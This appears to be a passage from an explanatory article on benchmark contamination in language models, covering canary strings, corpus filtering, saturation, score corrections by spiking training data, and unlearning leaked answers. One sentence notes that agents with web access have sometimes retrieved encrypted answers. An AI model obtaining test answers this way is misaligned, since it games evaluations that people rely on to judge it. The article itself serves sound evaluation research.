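The average task takes an expert seven hours, so the full set represents more than 9,000 hours of work, not counting an average of five reviews per task. To grade each model, three experts judged each of three attempts at the 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons that took over an hour each on average. An automatic grader reduces this work, but it agreed with the experts in only 66% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 71%.

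Patwardhan and colleagues report no test for exposure. In their first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. Its top ranking is weak evidence that OpenAI's models had no large advantage on OpenAI's test.

Writing a benchmark privately also can't stop its owner from training for it. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see if it could do better on GDPval, and that the model improved. The announcement gives no details of the training data, so readers can't tell whether the model became better at this kind of work or more familiar with the test.

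### Passwords and canary strings

Authors who want other people to rerun their test have to share the files. If they put the files in a password-protected archive, a crawler collects only unreadable data. Researchers can unpack the archive in a few seconds, but the protection ends as soon as somebody uploads an unpacked copy. Encryption has also sometimes failed to keep answers from agents with web access.

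A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random sequence of characters, that authors place in every test file. Developers can then delete any document that contains it. Searching for one exact string takes little compute and removes hardly any unrelated text.

The method fails if developers don't search for the marker or if the marker is separated from the test item. Someone who copies a question into a blog post will probably omit the marker, and a paraphrase won't include it either. The method also can't protect material that was public before the benchmark existed. The programmers who fixed Django's bugs had no reason to put a canary string in their code, so filtering out marked copies of SWE-bench would not remove the gold patches from Django's own code.

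When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended password protection, strict filtering by canary string and more privately written tests, but it did not measure how well any of these works. Researchers could test canary filtering by releasing two similar sets of questions, only one with a canary string, and later comparing how much of each set new models have memorized.

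### New human answers to old questions

Researchers can also keep a benchmark's questions and pay people to write new answers. This works best when a question has many good answers. A model that has memorised the published translation of a sentence no longer gets a perfect BLEU score by reciting it, because the new translator will have chosen different words. The model may still score higher than it would with its own translation, since the memorised one is professional work. New sentences are therefore safer than new translations of old ones. For a mathematics problem, a new writer would arrive at the same answer, so only a new problem helps.

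The gap between some models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is some of the best evidence that new material can change a result. But new material takes a lot of work to produce. Scale AI discarded more than two fifths of the problems its writers produced for GSM1k.

### Removing documents from the training corpus

Developers can search the corpus for test items, usually by n-gram overlap, and delete the documents that match. Wei and colleagues did this before training the Hubble models on randomly planted test items. They deleted 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to use, less than 0.002% of the corpus. Some short texts matched too many unrelated documents, so the researchers dropped those texts from the experiment instead.

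They inspected the deletions by hand and found that few were mistakes. This confirms that the filter removed little useful text, but not that it found every copy. As a further precaution, they included two test sets newer than the corpus.

Filters of this kind often miss paraphrases, and it is unclear how much that matters. In another Hubble experiment, models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions and their answers failed to answer the original questions. But fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MuSR stories raised Olmo 3's score considerably. Paraphrases may therefore do more harm late in training, when the datasets are small and resemble the tests. The GPQA paraphrases that leaked into Soofi S were in data of this kind.

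Wei and colleagues also suggest placing sensitive text early in training, where the Hubble models tended to forget it. Early placement is more useful for large sources that might contain some answers but are too valuable to lose, such as old copies of open-source programs. A developer who knows which documents contain test items can delete those documents instead.

### Replacing test items

Authors can limit the damage from later leaks by replacing test items regularly. This also helps with items that companies receive when outsiders test their models, if the authors retire those items before the next model appears.

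Releasing new editions of a benchmark requires a steady supply of new questions and makes scores less comparable, because one edition may be easier than another. To compare editions, evaluators can run older models on the new one, but companies eventually withdraw old models. Evaluators can also keep some questions in both editions, but those questions then have more time to leak.

### Why private benchmarks still saturate

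Hiding the answers does not keep a benchmark useful for ever. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to be reliable. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks:

saturation = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the uncertainty in that gap. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The uncertainty was about 3.4 points, so R was about 0.3 and saturation was 0.92 out of 1. Nearly half of the benchmarks had a saturation of 0.7 or higher.

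Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and conclude that hiding test data does not prevent saturation. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The study also measured saturation at one point in time rather than how quickly it developed, although the two groups were of similar age.

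Even a firm result would not mean that private benchmarks are as contaminated as public ones, because models can all reach the ceiling by becoming good at the task. Contamination can even reduce measured saturation, since the gap between scores would grow if one company's model trained on the answers and its rivals' models did not. The finding is a reason to expect that private benchmarks will also need harder questions eventually, but it does not justify publishing their answers.

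Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks, rotating hidden subsets of questions and using larger tests. They did not compare refreshed benchmarks with fixed ones, so the first two recommendations rest on general reasoning. They found less saturation in larger tests, but this follows partly from their formula, in which a larger test has less uncertainty and therefore a higher R.

### Planting test items on purpose

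Any of these controls can fail, so developers also need a way to correct an inflated score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that developers prepare for this before training by spiking the corpus, which means deliberately adding some test items, with a known number of copies of each, and keeping others out.

After training, the developer calculates a membership inference score, such as Min-K%++, for each of these items. The developer knows which items were in the corpus, so it can fit a curve that converts the score into a probability:

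c = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Here c is the estimated probability that the item was in the training corpus, and a and b are chosen to fit the known items. This curve, the memorisation predictor, can then be applied to the rest of the benchmark, where the developer doesn't know which items leaked.

The developer has to choose the planted items at random, so that they differ from the held-back ones only in exposure.

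### Two ways to adjust the score

The adjustments use four quantities:

- n is the number of questions in the benchmark.
- yᵢ is 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 if it did not.
- cᵢ is the estimated probability that question i was in the training corpus.
- qᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered question i correctly without exposure.

The uncorrected score is the average of all the yᵢ. The weighting estimator gives less weight to questions that probably leaked:

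corrected score = sum of (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ / sum of (1 − cᵢ)

A question with a cᵢ of 0.9 counts a tenth as much as one with a cᵢ of 0. If every cᵢ is 0 or 1, the formula drops the leaked questions and averages the rest.

The combined estimator keeps every question but replaces suspicious answers with a prediction:

corrected score = (1/n) × sum of [cᵢ × qᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ]

Suppose the model correctly answered a question with cᵢ = 0.9 and qᵢ = 0.3. The question then contributes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 instead of 1.

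The qᵢ come from a second predictor, the correctness predictor. In the best-performing version, Wei and colleagues measured the confidence of another language model, Qwen3 8B, in the right answer to each question. They fitted a curve that predicts the tested model's accuracy from this confidence, using questions outside the tested model's training corpus. This assumes that the same questions tend to be difficult for both models.

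### When the hardest questions leak

Dropping leaked questions corrects a model's score if those questions were as hard as the others. In the invented benchmark described earlier, 150 of the 500 questions had leaked. The model got 90% of those and 60% of the other 350 (210 questions) right, for an overall score of 69%. Dropping the leaked questions would lower its score to 60%.

Suppose instead that the leaked questions were very hard, and that without exposure the model would have got only 30 of the 150 (20%) right. Its true score is (210 + 30) / 500, or 48%. Dropping the leaked questions gives 210 / 350, or 60%, which is 12 points too high because the hard questions are removed along with the memorised answers.

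The combined estimator recovers the true score if its predictors are perfect. For the 350 clean questions, cᵢ is 0, so the formula keeps the model's actual scores, which add up to 210. For the 150 leaked questions, cᵢ is 1, so the formula uses only the qᵢ, which add up to 30. The total is 240 out of 500, or 48%.

The corrected score depends heavily on the qᵢ. If the correctness predictor underestimated how hard the leaked questions were and gave them an average qᵢ of 40% instead of 20%, the qᵢ would add up to 60 and the corrected score would be 54%.

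### Results on the Hubble models

The Hubble models come in pairs that can be used to check these corrections. Both models in a pair were trained on the same corpus in almost the same order, but only one was also trained on the planted test items. The clean model's score is therefore an estimate of what the contaminated model would have scored without exposure.

Wei and colleagues used the pair with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text. They set aside about half of the items to fit the predictors and used the rest to simulate 500-item tests in which 30% of the questions were leaked. The table gives the typical error in percentage points over 1,000 simulated MMLU tests. The "correctness predictor alone" averages all the qᵢ without using the model's real answers.

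| Leaked questions | No correction | Weighting | Correctness predictor alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

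The combined estimator did very well when the leaked questions were a random selection with many copies. With one copy, no method improved much on the uncorrected score. The memorisation predictor detected such items only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 56.3% against 50%. Even a direct comparison with the clean model reached only 52.9%. A single copy also did little harm in this experiment, but it may do more in larger models, which memorise from fewer copies.

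In the hard case, only 30% of the questions leaked, so the leak could add at most 30 points. The error was 29.2 points, which means the model went from getting almost none of the leaked questions right to getting almost all of them right. The combined estimator removed about half of this error, leaving the score 15.4 points off.

When the leaked questions were easy, correction made the score much worse. The model would have answered nearly all of them correctly anyway, but the combined estimator treated many of its right answers as memorised. A developer who sees only the contaminated model's score can't tell whether the leaked questions were easy or hard. The correctness predictor is meant to distinguish the two, but it didn't do so well enough in these tests.

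The weighting estimator has a different problem, which is probably that the memorisation predictor's probabilities are too cautious. With 64 or more copies, the predictor ranked every leaked MMLU question above practically every clean one. If it had also given leaked questions a probability of 1 and clean ones 0, random leakage would have left an error of only about 1.5 points, due to chance, but the actual error was 6.4. The probabilities are probably too cautious because the developer fits one curve to all the planted items, including those with a single copy, which look much like clean ones.

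Results also varied between benchmarks. On PopQA, where models write short factual answers, heavy random leakage caused an error of 24.0 points. The combined estimator reduced the error to 9.1 points, while the correctness predictor alone reduced it to 1.4.

Wei and colleagues also tried estimated performance gain, an existing method that needs no planted items and that Singh and colleagues used in their corpus searches. They replaced the corpus search with Min-K%++ and again chose the threshold that made the gain look most significant. The method usually flagged about 60% of the questions, twice the share that had leaked. On PIQA, with one copy of each leaked question, it increased the error from 0.9 to 9.5 points.

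### How many items to plant

The memorisation predictor has only two parameters to fit, and about 10 planted examples were enough for the weighting estimator. Using more examples doesn't help with items that the model saw only once, because the signal from those items is very weak.

The correctness predictor needs several hundred clean questions, which weakens the case for the combined estimator. A developer with 400 questions that the model has never seen could test the model on them directly, and the standard error of that score would be at most 2.5 points. With 10 questions, the standard error could be as high as 16 points, so weighting is most useful when there are very few clean questions.

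Developers may not need to plant items from every benchmark. A predictor fitted to Wikipedia passages reduced the MMLU error from 13.1 to 5.5 points under heavy random leakage, nearly as well as one fitted to MMLU itself (4.7). But at 16 copies, the Wikipedia predictor increased the error slightly, from 6.4 to 6.9 points.

Planting seems to do little damage to the model. All the planted copies in Hubble, which included books and biographies as well as test items, made up 0.016% of the larger corpus, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability. The main obstacle is that only the developer can plant items. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers release the planted items so that outsiders can run their own audits, but they would also need the model's token probabilities to use this method.

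The simulations cover only exact copies and answers that are either right or wrong. They also leave out any improvement that leaked questions bring to the rest of the benchmark, an effect Wei and colleagues regard as real learning. Neither estimator would therefore remove a gain like the one Olmo 3 made on the half of MuSR it had not trained on.

In principle, yᵢ could instead be the score for a translated sentence, or indicate whether raters preferred the model's reply to a physician's. The combined estimator could then correct a score whether exposure had raised or lowered it, but nobody in these studies tried this.

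### Unlearning leaked answers

Another option is to make the model behave as if it had never trained on the answers. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, June 2026) describes a method that needs neither a clean model nor a list of leaked questions, but does need several versions of the contaminated model, trained on the same data in different orders. Sun and colleagues expect a memorised answer to depend on when the model saw the question, so the versions should disagree about it but agree on an answer that follows from a lot of other training text.

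For each question, Sun and colleagues calculate σ, the standard deviation of the probability that the versions give the correct option. They then multiply that probability by

α = 1 − 2σ

If a version gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 and σ is 0.25, then α is 0.5 and the probability falls to 0.45. The other options share the remaining 0.55 in their original proportions. Sun and colleagues call this adjustment debiasing. For unlearning, they change the model itself by training it further with the adjusted probabilities as its target.

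They tested both on models with 3 billion parameters, using five versions of each. The models had trained on a random half of each benchmark. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama model on MMLU-Pro. The last column is the average of the two halves, which is the accuracy an evaluator would see without knowing what had leaked.

| Version | Leaked half | Clean half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
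| Without exposure | 43.4% | 42.2% | 42.8% |
| Contaminated | 60.6% | 42.2% | 51.4% |
| After debiasing | 43.7% | 30.0% | 36.9% |
| After unlearning | 52.1% | 33.3% | 42.7% |

Debiasing brought the score on the leaked half almost exactly to the right level, but it lowered the score on questions that had never leaked by 12.2 points. The formula can only lower the probability of the correct option, so any adjustment to a clean question can only make its score worse. Unlearning gives almost the right total, but only because two opposite errors of nearly 9 points cancel.

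In Sun and colleagues' own results, their method lowered accuracy on the clean halves of the two benchmarks by about 6 to 18 points across the two models, although they describe it as preserving performance on uncontaminated data. The method did bring the probabilities for individual leaked questions closer to a clean model's than rewording the questions or shuffling the options did.

Few companies release several versions of a model, and the debiasing step works only for questions with fixed options. Unlearning also changes the model, so the evaluator is no longer testing the one people use.

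### What a study should report

No correction works in every case, so readers need enough information to judge the risk of exposure themselves. A study that compares a model with human references should report:

- who wrote the references, and the earliest date on which each was public anywhere, including drafts and forum posts
- whether the question, the reference or both were public, and whether they appeared together
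- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, the training cutoff if the developer discloses it, and whether the model could search the web
- any search or memorisation test, with its threshold, its control texts and whether it looked for the question or the reference
- separate scores for older and newer items, with the number of items in each group
- the uncorrected score beside any corrected one, and how the researchers calibrated the correction.

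Scores also need a margin of error, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend. For a score of 69% on 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points in either direction. A corrected score should usually have a wider interval, because the predictors add their own errors.

When a benchmark compares a model with people, researchers should also report how much the model's answers overlap with the human ones, and how much two independent human answers overlap with each other. For survey data, they should state whether the published percentages, the individual responses or both were available before the model's training cutoff.

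Developers of private benchmarks can't publish their reference answers without exposing them. They can still describe how they collected the answers, let an independent group inspect them, and release old items after replacing them. Researchers who did not test for exposure should say so in their papers, which few of the medical chatbot studies did.
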